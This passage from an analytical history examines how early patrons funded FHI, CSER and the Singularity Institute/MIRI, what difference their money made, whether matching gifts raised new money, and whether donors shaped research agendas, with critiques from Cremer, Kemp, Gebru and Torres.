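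More money would still have made FHI larger. Around late 2012, it advertised a post and wanted to hire four of the applicants but could afford only one. It hired a second a year later, and a third went to a different project that Ó hÉigeartaigh considered valuable. Beckstead was told that a researcher cost about £55,000 a year, or £77,000 with travel, events and a share of administration, and typically produced four papers. At that rate, a gift of £60,000 might add four papers a year, but some of the researchers funded by such gifts would otherwise have done useful work elsewhere.

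In Cambridge, Tallinn's money and his personal involvement had different effects. Without him, Price would still have moved to Cambridge and Martin Rees would still have worried about biotechnology, but there is no sign that they would have started a centre together in 2012. Rees had published *Our Final Century* nine years earlier without founding one.

The £60,000 would have been easier to replace. Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz gave soon afterwards for much the same activities, and any of Price's wealthier acquaintances could in principle have paid for a part-time manager. However, by the time Wage and Elenowitz gave, the centre had a famous board and had come close to winning a European grant, so they might not have funded the original proposal from three men with other jobs.

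Tallinn's money may have been most useful after the European Research Council rejected the bid. A lack of staff was already holding CSER back, and Ó hÉigeartaigh said there were more opportunities than he could take. By April 2014 he was preparing an application to a major foundation for £1.5 million, 25 times the seed funding. Another foundation, which usually paid half the cost of a project, had expressed interest, and CSER hoped to count its small private gifts towards the other half. The seed money might therefore have helped to bring in a much larger grant.

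Without it, CSER might well have survived as an occasional lecture series run by busy professors and opened as a full research centre a year or two later than it did. It would probably still have been in Cambridge, because Price and Rees were there.

### Who might have replaced the patrons

A patron's counterfactual difference depends partly on how many similar donors could have given instead. In 2013 there seem to have been few. Shulman told GiveWell that he knew of no major philanthropist who gave to prevent global catastrophes mainly for the sake of future generations. The Skoll Global Threats Fund gave away about $10 million in 2011, but mostly for work on climate change, according to Open Philanthropy.

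Smaller donors offered more potential. Shulman thought many effective altruists cared about the distant future but did not know where to give, and that a GiveWell recommendation would attract a lot of them. This makes it more plausible that the institutes could have replaced a lost patron in 2013 than in 2005, when the effective altruism movement did not exist. But the money might have depended on GiveWell, which was then sceptical of the Singularity Institute.

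### Institutes without a comparable patron

The natural check is to see what happened to similar organizations that did not have a patron like Thiel, Martin or Tallinn. Three possible examples are the Lifeboat Foundation, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which studied the dangers of building products atom by atom.

| Body | Budget | Staff | Evidence of survival | Large donors |
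|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifeboat Foundation | Unknown | Unknown | Gave an award in 2012; on Open Philanthropy's list in 2014 | Tallinn among its ten largest donors from 2007, sums unknown |
| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | Unknown | At least a director of research in 2014 | GiveWell interviewed its co-founder in August 2014 | Unknown |
| GCRI | About $140,000 in 2018 | About 1.5 full-time workers in 2018 | Annual reports up to 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, nearly $450,000 by June 2022 |

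The Lifeboat Foundation is a poor example of how an organization fares without wealthy supporters, because Tallinn supported both it and the Singularity Institute. When the Lifeboat Foundation (2012) gave him its Guardian Award, it described him as one of its ten largest donors since 2007, three years before he became one of the ten largest at the Singularity Institute. A small charity's tenth-largest donor may give very little, so this ranking does not make him comparable to Thiel.

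Even less is known about the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. Coefficient Giving's interview summary *Chris Phoenix, Co-Founder and Director of Research, Center for Responsible Nanotechnology* (2014) shows that Phoenix still used the title of director of research in August 2014. This is only slight evidence that the centre was active, because a person can keep a title at an organisation that has no money and does no work.

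GCRI is the most useful of the three. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett met at a risk analysis conference and founded it in 2011. It operates as a project of a larger charity, Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, and shares that charity's tax-exempt status, so its founders did not have to set up their own charity. Baum reported in *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute 2018-2019 Updates* that GCRI published six research papers in 2018 and ran outreach to the US Congress on AI and national security. He wanted $1.5 million to pay three people for three years and had raised $250,000.

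GCRI's budget was about $93,000 per full-time worker, and FHI's in 2013 was about $92,000, including Oxford's overheads. The figures are five years apart, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the institutes differed mainly in how many people they could afford. Two determined founders could keep a respectable but very small institute going for years without a large patron.

By June 2022, GCRI had received nearly $450,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for Tallinn, according to EA Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute*. This was more than three times its 2018 budget. CSER had received just over $200,000 from the same fund by then, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. GCRI's early years show what an institute could do before it had a patron's money, but its survival into the 2020s may have depended on that money.

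Even perfect records of these six organizations could not establish what the patrons caused. All six lasted for years, so their survival hardly varies, and the only one known to have closed, FHI, had some of the largest grants. Even if the three with main patrons had survived and the other three had failed, the pattern could be chance, since three survivors picked at random from the six would be those same three one time in 20.

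Patrons did not choose whom to fund at random, since an institute that is likely to succeed is also more likely to impress a donor. Martin's money went to a university that could attract good researchers anyway, and Tallinn chose colleagues who were already eminent. The organisations also differed in subject, country and leadership, and groups that failed quickly for lack of money may have left no record.

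### Whether matching raised new money

Thiel, Tallinn and Martin all offered matching gifts, which are meant to persuade other people to give. But other donors might have given the same amount without the match, and the matching donor might have given the whole sum anyway.

The best evidence on other donors comes from experiments in which a charity sends different letters to randomly chosen groups of people. *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (Dean Karlan and John List, 2007) reports one such experiment with about 50,000 past donors to a US political charity. Offering to match donations raised the money given per letter by 19%, not counting the match itself. Offering two or three dollars for each dollar given worked no better than offering one.

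Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul (2011) found a less encouraging result in *Matched Fundraising*, an experiment with letters to opera-goers in Munich. People gave most when the letter announced that a donor had already made a large gift. They gave less of their own money when the letter offered that donor's money as a match. On this evidence, a charity that can keep a large gift either way should announce it rather than offer it as a match.

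If the 19% figure applied to Thiel's first drive, other donors would have given about $84,000 of their $100,000 without the match. The match would then have raised only $16,000 if Thiel would have given his own $100,000 regardless, or $116,000 if he gave it only because others did. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, because the Singularity Institute's supporters were few and unusually committed, and Thiel's name may have impressed them more than an anonymous donor's would have.

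The institute's finances suggest that the effect may have been larger. Other donors gave it $100,000 in two months, and it had held about $32,000 a year earlier. But the institute was also expanding its fundraising in 2006, so the match was not the only change.

The match that Tallinn and Edwin Evans offered in December 2010 may have moved some gifts from one year to another. Donations fell by 12% in 2011, possibly because people who had meant to give in the spring gave in December or January to claim the match. Other explanations, such as a smaller gift from Thiel, are just as plausible.

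Fundraisers can also redirect donations without offering a match. In the discussion under Reinhart's article, Louie Helm asked readers to donate through the institute's page on Causes, a Facebook fundraising service, to raise its ranking. One reader who already gave regularly considered switching to the page so that friends would notice. That would have raised the page's total but not the institute's income, and Causes would have kept 4.75%.

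The letter experiments are not much help in judging Martin's challenge at Oxford because the gifts were so large. Donors of at least $1 million usually negotiate with a university for months, and some who gave through the challenge were probably already interested in giving to Oxford. A donor who had planned to pay for vaccine research in a medical department might have given through Martin's school instead to have the gift doubled. The school would have gained $1 million from that donor, but Oxford as a whole would have gained only Martin's share. Given his deadline and the financial crisis, some of the money was probably new, or at least came sooner, but the proportion is unknown.

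### Larger funders from 2015

Elon Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 changed the scale of the field. A year earlier, all the organisations working on global catastrophic risk in general had a combined budget of a few million dollars. Ough calls Musk's gift the first major funding for AI safety work. Like the earlier patrons, Musk was an individual, but researchers could receive his money through the institute without knowing him.

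Open Philanthropy began supporting MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, with $500,000 in 2016. That was 22% of MIRI's donations for the year, about the same share as Thiel's in 2014. The next year it awarded $3.75 million over three years and aimed to supply about half of MIRI's budget, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017). The grant's $1.25 million a year equaled 59% of MIRI's spending in 2017 but only 34% in 2018, because MIRI was growing quickly. Open Philanthropy added $2.65 million over two years in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020.

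MIRI thus became much richer but no less dependent on its largest donor. If anything, it relied more heavily on Open Philanthropy in 2017 than it had on Thiel in 2010. But it now had larger reserves, and Open Philanthropy, with its published target and three-year grant, gave more warning of its plans than Thiel had.

After 2020, MIRI depended more on its reserves than on any current donor. ProPublica's figures show that it received $25.8 million in donations in 2021 but only $596,000 in 2024, when it spent $6.5 million. It had $15.2 million at the end of 2024, enough for about three more years if it kept losing money at that year's rate. Even if every 2024 donor had stopped giving, MIRI would not have had to close soon.

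The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's donor list of April 2026 shows how far the early patrons had fallen behind.

| Donor | Lifetime total | Compared with Thiel's foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $15,925,143 | 9.8 times |
| Vitalik Buterin, inventor of the digital currency Ether | $5,411,216 | 3.3 times |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $3,372,000 | 2.1 times |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1,631,447 | Equal |
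| Thiel Foundation | $1,627,000 | |
| Jed McCaleb | $773,137 | 0.5 times |

Tallinn's entry probably understates his importance, because much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money is his. If all of it were his, his total would be about $5 million, three times Thiel's.

The totals for recent donors include matching funds, so the same $10,000 could count twice, once for the donor who triggered a match and once for the person who paid for it. Even with any double counting, the entries add up to only about $40 million, while donors gave MIRI $61.6 million from 2010 to 2024 alone. At least $21 million must therefore have come from people who gave less than $5,000 or did not want MIRI to name them, and one of MIRI's largest donors may be among them.

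In a lifetime total, a dollar from 2010 also counts the same as a dollar from 2020. Thiel's $250,000 would have paid for nearly five months of the institute's work in 2010, but only about two weeks in 2024.

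## Influence on research questions

Peter Thiel supplied 27% of the Singularity Institute's income in 2010, but that figure does not show whether he influenced what its researchers studied. Even a donor who funds half an institute can leave its work alone, while someone who funds only one post can decide what its holder does.

### Selection, direction and anticipation

Donors can influence research through donor selection, which means choosing whom to fund without telling them what to study, or through donor direction, which means telling recipients what to do or attaching conditions to the money. Researchers may also guess what donors like and adjust their work without being asked.

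A patron can influence research questions by selecting researchers, by directing their work, or because researchers anticipate the patron's wishes. For example, a rich man worried about volcanoes is selecting if he gives money to a geologist because she already studies eruptions, and directing if he makes her promise to study Iceland. If she comes to believe that floods are more dangerous but doesn't publish her paper in case he stops funding her, she is anticipating his wishes, and he may never find out.

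| Kind of influence | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Donor selection | Records of whom a donor turned down as well as whom he funded; growth in the ideas he favours, among people who already held them |
| Donor direction | Gift agreements, reporting duties and letters; a change of subject soon after a gift |
| Anticipation | Private testimony and abandoned drafts; a gap between what researchers say in public and in private |

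Peter Thiel, James Martin and Jaan Tallinn each chose whom to fund. The effect of these choices is hard to measure because nobody has published a list of the people they turned down.

Funders other than individual patrons gave the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) its clearest direction on research questions. The reinsurer Amlin brought its own question, and the project ended in 2015 with a scoring system for the risk that insurers' shared models create. FHI already had a link to the subject through Peter Taylor, a research associate who had earlier started a network to bring scientific knowledge of risk to the insurance industry.

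The European Union's grant committed FHI to work on human enhancement. Sandberg quotes an online comment, written on FHI's behalf, complaining that without enough private money "we have to chase academic funding pots" and do less relevant work. The writer hoped to attract private donors, which gave them a reason to stress the point, but the complaint fits the projects FHI took on. Patrons' money probably gave FHI's researchers more freedom than public grants did.

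Some private money came with a stated purpose. Alexander Tamas paid for a post in AI safety, so he directed the work of its holder, but not that of the institute. The Oxford school's 2011 grant was for studying long-range technological change and its possible effects on society, which was broad enough to cover anything from superintelligent machines to the automation of office work.

Researchers may choose their questions by anticipating what a donor wants. Those on short contracts have more reason to worry about a donor's opinion than those with permanent jobs, so most of FHI's staff were more exposed to this pressure than Huw Price, who had a Cambridge professorship. There is no known case from before 2015 of a researcher at any of the three institutions dropping a paper to please a patron, but this is the kind of influence that people are least likely to record.

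### What the three institutions studied

The Singularity Institute had the narrowest agenda. Most of its technical work was on Friendly AI, including how to keep an AI's goals good after it rewrote itself.

Its interest in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, came from the same problem. An AI might have to deal with exact copies of itself, which humans never do. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an agent should choose as if it were determining the result of its decision calculation everywhere that calculation is carried out. For example, two identical programs might each have to decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate. In the usual analysis, each treats the other's choice as fixed and does better by refusing. Yudkowsky argued that each should cooperate, because identical programs will make the same choice.

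The institute's workshops of 2012 and 2013 continued in this mathematical direction. Its work tended towards abstract problems that had no obvious appeal for Thiel, who wanted faster technology. A count of its output by topic would mean little, because much of it was blog posts and conference talks, and a short post is not equivalent to a technical paper.

FHI studied a much wider range of questions. In FHI's first progress report, from April 2006, Nick Bostrom called its agenda "opportunistic", meaning that staff would take up whichever questions were open to analysis and most useful to humanity. On the website for its 2008 conference, FHI described global catastrophic risk as one of four linked research programmes.

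The website of the now-closed Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) lists the institute's key papers by subject. The count below covers papers dated 2005 to 2014 and leaves out books and three papers that Bostrom wrote before FHI existed. It keeps the website's headings but combines AI safety with AI governance. It counts each paper once, with "The superintelligent will", which appears under both AI and enhancement, counted under AI.

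| Subject | 2005 to 2009 | 2010 to 2014 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential and catastrophic risk | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Human enhancement | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| AI safety and governance | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ethical theory | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Effective altruism | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Digital minds | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Grand futures", such as settling other galaxies | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Other | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 13 | 23 |

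Whoever chose these papers did so in hindsight and probably favoured work that later seemed important. Only five papers on the list date from 2005 to 2007, a small part of what FHI published in those years. Many of the missing papers may have been written for the European enhancement project.

FHI's technical reports provide a check, because the Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* includes the whole series. Nine date from 2008 to 2013, and none from 2014. Based on the short descriptions in *Link dump future of humanity institute technical reports*, three are mainly about AI, three about probability and decision-making, two about catastrophic risk and one about copying a human brain in a computer. Both reports on catastrophic risk date from 2008, and all three on AI from 2010 or later. This count has a different bias, since FHI used the series for work that was too brief, technical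 or unusual for a journal. Two of the nine are also on the list of key papers, so adding the totals together would count them twice.

Neither list has a separate heading for forecasting, but FHI did some. At the 2008 conference it asked participants to estimate the chance of various disasters before 2100, and in 2011 it polled people at another conference about when and how machine intelligence might arrive. These were informal surveys of people who had chosen to attend, so they are better evidence of what the field believed than of the risks themselves.

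By both counts, FHI seems to have turned towards AI around 2010. According to Sandberg, this was because Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*. The enhancement work was ending at about the same time, partly because FHI's researchers had decided it would make less difference than work on AI or catastrophic risk. FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011 and circulated an early draft of the book there. It hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

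Bostrom had started working on AI before the school awarded its grant for future technology. Private donors may have helped the subject grow faster afterwards, because some were particularly willing to fund it. FHI had also continued its work on catastrophe while the European Union was funding research on human enhancement. *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, a case study from Britain's national research assessment (REF), lists relevant publications from 2005, 2008, 2009 and 2010.

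The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) hired its first research team after 2014, so its plans are better evidence than its publications. It intended to study several dangers from technology. Of the four lead applicants for its European grant, only Bostrom was writing mainly about AI at the time.

### The "gateway drugs" remark

By 2018 CSER's researchers were studying climate change, nuclear war and bioweapons as well as AI. Tallinn told Popular Science that the subjects other than AI were "really just gateway drugs". He hoped that people would come because of more widely accepted threats and stay because they worried about superintelligent machines taking over. He told a fellow guest who tried to discuss the news at a college dinner that he was "not interested in near-term risks".

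The remark is strong evidence of what Tallinn wanted in 2018, but weaker evidence of what he wanted in 2012, when he helped found the centre. He described the effect he hoped the other research would have on people, and did not claim to have told anybody what to study. His plan also gave him a reason not to interfere with that research. Climate scientists could make AI look more respectable only if they joined the centre, and they would hardly have joined one that only pretended to study the climate.

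CSER was still studying all four of its subjects in 2018, although AI safety had become much more respectable since 2014. Of the three researchers whom its director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, gave as examples of its growth, only one worked on AI. If Tallinn's preference for AI had governed CSER, most of its posts should have gone to AI, and the other subjects should have shrunk as AI safety gained respectability. Without a full list of posts and publications, it is impossible to say what share AI had.

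Tallinn's hope partly came true. CSER, which had a broad remit, led within four years to a centre devoted to AI when Price and his colleagues opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in 2016. But a separate grant paid for the new centre, and CSER did not have to give up its other work.

Tallinn's main influence on the Cambridge agenda was probably to add AI to it. If Martin Rees had founded the centre without him, it might well have treated AI as a minor subject, because Rees was more worried about biotechnology. Tallinn doesn't seem to have pushed other topics out.

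### Criticisms of wealthy donors' influence

One of the most detailed criticisms came from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at two of these institutes, FHI and CSER respectively. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they objected to what they called the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk. They wrote that this approach combines transhumanism with total utilitarianism, which aims at the largest possible sum of well-being, and strong longtermism, which often puts effects on the far future ahead of effects on people alive now.

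Cremer and Kemp thought this combination was rare in the world's population but attractive to the field's funders. They complained that billionaires and millionaires supplied a disproportionate share of the money and often held advisory positions. They considered this both undemocratic and risky, because a group of people who think differently makes fewer mistakes than a group of similar experts.

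Cremer and Kemp also explained how an ideology could limit the questions researchers ask. By Bostrom's definition, a world that permanently stops developing technology has suffered an existential catastrophe, even if its people live justly and comfortably for a billion years. Someone who accepts this has little reason to study how to halt a dangerous technology altogether. Cremer and Kemp noticed that scholars in the field were more willing to consider bans on risky biological research than on AI, and suspected that this was because AI was central to the future those scholars wanted.

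The record to 2014 gives this complaint some support, since none of the 23 papers counted above has a title about halting or banning a technology. But donors may not have been the cause, because Bostrom published his definition in 2002, before Martin had paid for anything at FHI. Yudkowsky has also since called for a treaty to stop the race to superintelligence, and Tallinn for limits on training new models, so one of the field's founders and one of its main patrons both came to support what Cremer and Kemp said the field avoided.

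Most of their evidence about money comes from after 2014. The main exception is Tallinn's part in founding CSER. From the later period, they list Elon Musk's $10 million for the Future of Life Institute, a $25 million programme backed by Vitalik Buterin, and Open Philanthropy's grants, which by December 2021 included $196 million for work on risks from AI. They do not list Thiel or Martin.

Their evidence about ideas does cover the earlier years, including Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2003 and a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men. The survey shows how narrow one movement was, but not how many people at FHI or the Singularity Institute shared its views, or whether donors had anything to do with it.

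The evidence on dissent comes from Cremer's *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), a post published with her and Kemp's paper. The two had shown drafts to more than 20 reviewers and were on their 28th version. Cremer wrote that some senior scholars tried to stop publication, largely for fear of offending funders, and told the pair privately that criticising leading effective altruists could lose them funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. She said she and Kemp did not know whether the fear was justified.

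Several funders denied this in replies under the post. One wrote that such criticism would not count against the authors or their institutes in his decisions, and another that whoever had issued the warning "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The manager of a third fund said it was interested in paying for critiques. If they were sincere, this was a clear case of anticipation, in which researchers tried to suppress a paper that the funders did not mind. The replies cannot have removed the fear entirely, because rejected applicants seldom learn the real reason.

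A disagreement in the comments showed a weakness in the distinction between selecting researchers and directing them. One commenter thought it obviously acceptable for an animal rights foundation to prefer applicants who care about animals. Another replied that a funder who keeps checking whether researchers still share its starting point may end up judging whether they have reached its conclusions. A donor who reselects the same people every three years can therefore direct them without giving instructions. FHI's first grant lasted three years, so this could have happened there, but the school renewed the grant while FHI was changing subjects.

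Cremer's testimony is about 2021, when one foundation was far richer than the field's other funders. A researcher who annoyed Thiel in 2010 could still hope for money from Tallinn or the Oxford school. The pressure on researchers was probably weaker in 2010, although dissenters from those years may have kept quiet.

Cremer and Kemp (2024) made the charge sharper in a summary they added when they republished the paper in an anthology, writing that the dominant approach suited "the interests of elites who are also contributing to existential risk". The charge applies to the earlier period, since Thiel and Tallinn were both early investors in DeepMind.

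In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build AI and found that teams took more precautions when fewer of them were competing, a result that investors in new AI companies might not have welcomed. FHI published the work while Tallinn was on DeepMind's board. Teams in the model also took more precautions when they agreed with one another's values and when skill mattered more than willingness to take risks. More surprisingly, they took the greatest risks when they knew how capable they or their rivals were.

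Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) made a broader ideological criticism. They traced the ambition to build general AI back to the eugenics movement, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They made this connection through a group of beliefs they call "TESCREAL", an acronym that covers transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and others. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, summarises the criticism on its web page *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Jaiswal (2025) reports in a summary of their paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, that they named Thiel and Tallinn among the wealthy backers.

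Gebru and Torres's history starts well before 2000 and covers the years of the early patrons. It is better evidence that donors and researchers had shared intellectual origins than that donors influenced the research. Thiel and Yudkowsky could both have taken ideas from the transhumanists of the 1990s without either changing the other's beliefs. To show influence, Gebru and Torres would need cases in which researchers changed their questions after receiving money, or in which donors passed over equally good applicants with different beliefs.

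The TESCREAL label may also hide disagreements that matter here. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan, a writer on effective altruism, described the beliefs as only loosely connected and asked whether the term was informative. By 2025 Thiel was comparing Yudkowsky to the Antichrist, which is hard to reconcile with a single programme. Even so, both men assumed in 2005 that superhuman AI was possible and worth planning for.

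In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues focused more on how a community produces knowledge than on donors' beliefs. They studied online forums, career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They argue that the same community recruits members, pays them, publishes their work and judges it, so each activity strengthens the others. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which calls their study an ethnography, notes that the community relies on trust and reputation and warns that its members may all come to think alike. It recommends that researchers publish their materials so that outsiders can check them.

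Ahmed and colleagues date the community to the early 2000s, but their main example of funding is from 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund spent heavily on it before his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt. Nothing comparable happened before 2014, though the arrangement they describe had begun to form. FHI started the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006. The blog led to LessWrong, where the Singularity Institute found readers, fellows and donors. Unrestricted gifts helped pay for this. Patrons could therefore have influenced which questions the next group of researchers thought worth asking, even if they never mentioned a research question themselves.

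### Replies to the critics

Defenders of the early institutes can answer that the researchers held their views before they had patrons. This argument is most convincing for FHI. According to Ough, Bostrom was already writing in 2001 that nanotechnology and machine intelligence could interfere with humanity's path to a "transhuman future". He therefore had both his subject and the outlook that Cremer and Kemp dislike four years before Martin's gift. In Ough's later chapter, Sandberg describes Bostrom as at his best when explaining why some question is "the most important thing in the universe", and it was Bostrom who impressed Martin.

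Yudkowsky, too, was writing about superintelligence before he had any patron, and he persuaded Tallinn. At Cambridge, Rees was also interested in existential risk before he had a patron. Price, however, began to take AI seriously after meeting Tallinn, though this was before Tallinn had given Cambridge any money.

This shows that patrons did not buy opinions, but they could still have influenced which questions were studied by choosing whom to fund. Suppose ten researchers each study one danger, and two of them study AI. If a donor pays for those two to hire four assistants each, AI's share of the field rises from 20% to 56% (10 of 18 people) without anyone changing their mind. In such a small field, even modest gifts could have this effect.

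The three donors disagreed enough that no institute could have pleased them all, but all had made their money from computers or the internet, and none had started from the worries of, for example, a farmer facing drought. Their disagreements were more useful to an institute that had several donors. The Singularity Institute could have paid its bills without Thiel in 2010, so it could differ from him, whereas CSER began with almost no money apart from Tallinn's.

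University control of appointments gave FHI some protection from its donors' influence. Sandberg recalls that some recruits had to produce work that the outside academics on its hiring panels would understand, so a patron could not simply have a friend appointed. But this replaced one outside influence with another, because FHI's staff felt strong pressure to write papers that philosophers would recognise as philosophy. Donors could also decide whether a post existed, as Tamas did, and leave the university to choose who filled it. CSER had made hardly any research appointments by 2014. The Singularity Institute had no such protection, because it never answered to a university and its board included three major donors in 2011.

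The last defence of the patrons' influence is that nobody else would have paid for the research. This is largely true of AI safety. Hardly any other funder was interested in it before 2014, so the patrons did not divert researchers from work that someone else was offering to support. The defence is much less true of climate change and nuclear security, on which US philanthropists alone already spent far more than these institutes did, or of human enhancement, which had European funding.

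Later evidence also suggests that money and research do not follow each other closely. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis of funding and attention in that field, found that the two "almost never arrive together". Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, received about 37 times as much scientific attention as would be expected from its roughly $1 million in grants, while money for AI governance came before the publications. This weakens any simple claim that donors determine what researchers study. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the grant figure excludes the salaries of the many interpretability researchers who work at companies.

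A lack of other funders also does not explain why patrons chose one neglected subject over another. Tallinn could have spent his money on engineered pandemics or supervolcanoes, which other philanthropists also neglected, but he chose AI because Yudkowsky had convinced him it was the greatest danger.
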